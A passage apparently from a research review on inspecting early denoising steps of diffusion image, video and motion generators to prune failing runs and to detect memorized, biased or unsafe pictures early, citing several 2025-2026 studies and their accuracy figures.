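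Decoding the clean-image estimate at the same point and giving it to an ordinary scorer worked much worse, with a correlation of about 0.52 for a scorer whose scores Probe-Select predicted with a correlation of 0.98. The estimate may contain too little information, or the scorer may work poorly on blurry images. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, provide evidence that the scorer is much of the problem. They gave clean-image estimates from step 8 of 40 to an AI model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it specific questions such as "Are there exactly four bananas?" For pairs of runs in which one finished picture was right and the other wrong, they counted how often each method ranked the right one higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

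| What the prompt specifies | Specific questions | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative position | 87% | 57% |
| Number of objects | 86% | 52% |
| Two different objects | 73% | 61% |
| Color | 62% | 52% |

The layout is often readable in the estimate a fifth of the way through, at least by a program that is given the right question. The low figure for color doesn't mean that color appears late, because answers to the same questions about finished pictures were right only 68% of the time.

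Fan and colleagues used the answers to cut eight runs to four at step 8 and to two at step 16. This took less than half the computation of finishing all eight, and raised the share of correct pictures from 68% for a single run to 82%. Their position questions used the same geometric rule as the benchmark, which probably helped, but the method also did better on average on two benchmarks with different scoring.

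Stopping bad runs early saves less computation when most runs are acceptable. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examines generators of human movement, which sometimes make a figure float above the ground. When the clean estimate showed floating 20% of the way through a run, the finished motion also floated in about 80% of cases. Stopping those runs saved 3% to 10% of the computation, and a perfect detector would have saved 7% to 23%. An early check can save at most the share of runs that would be thrown away multiplied by the share of each run still to come. Probe-Select saves 64% because it throws away four runs out of five.

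The best time to check also varies between videos. In *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), a dog in one video was recognizable early, while a shark in another stayed ambiguous until later steps. The paper's detector therefore checks a preview at every step, and each check takes about 39 milliseconds.

### Memorized, biased and unsafe pictures

Generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which can violate privacy or copyright. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests two measurements for detecting this in a small model that makes 32-pixel pictures in 18 steps without a prompt. One measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in its input, and the other measures how uneven its activations are. A separate small network turns the history of either measurement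 into a score.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If 18 independent checks each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 60% of non-memorized runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Jing and colleagues set their threshold using the highest score from each of several hundred non-memorized runs, which limits the false-alarm rate per run. Their detectors caught more than 99% of memorized runs, with false alarms in 2% to 5% of the others. In one example, the alarm came at step 8. The test was easier than real use because they left out pictures that only partly resembled a training picture.

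Detection can come even earlier when there is a prompt. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, detect memorization in two versions of Stable Diffusion from pure noise, by comparing the network's predictions with and without the prompt. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) helps explain why this works. If the network has learned one training picture and its caption well enough, the prompted clean-image estimate can reproduce that picture at the first step. That estimate is sharp rather than blurred because there is effectively only one picture to average. A person might notice a sharp first estimate too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

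Bias is harder to catch in a single run, because one picture of a male doctor isn't biased. A monitor would have to predict an attribute such as gender in each run and keep count over many runs. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes classifiers that predict gender, age and race from activations and become more accurate as the image gets cleaner. Other work aims to reduce bias by changing the early steps. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) shows that background color, the biased feature in a set of colored digits, appears first in the intermediate images, and suggests adding noise at early steps. The method in *Strike a POSE* (2026) averages the predictions for both genders during the early steps, so that the layout doesn't depend on gender, and then follows the requested gender.

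*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.45% accuracy for a detector of unsafe pictures that uses the predicted noise at step 5 of 50. But the labels describe the prompts rather than the resulting pictures. The detector was trained on 1,400 prompts from an unsafe collection and 1,400 ordinary photo captions. Because the predicted noise depends on the prompt, the detector may have learned to recognize the kind of prompt. That is useful for blocking disguised requests, but it doesn't show that the detector can tell how a particular picture will turn out.

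In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) labeled the finished pictures instead, with people labeling the test set. The detector converts the noisy latent at step 20 of 50 into a rough 128-pixel picture, filters out fine detail and classifies the result. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.86 and 0.90 on five generators used in its training. On four new generators it was between 0.74 and 0.88, and in the worst case the detector missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. An ordinary image classifier flagged all the same noisy pictures as unsafe, which would give an F1 score of 0.62 to 0.73. The researchers attribute their detector's robustness partly to its training, which began with clean pictures and gradually added noisier ones. They found that filtering out fine detail also improved its accuracy.
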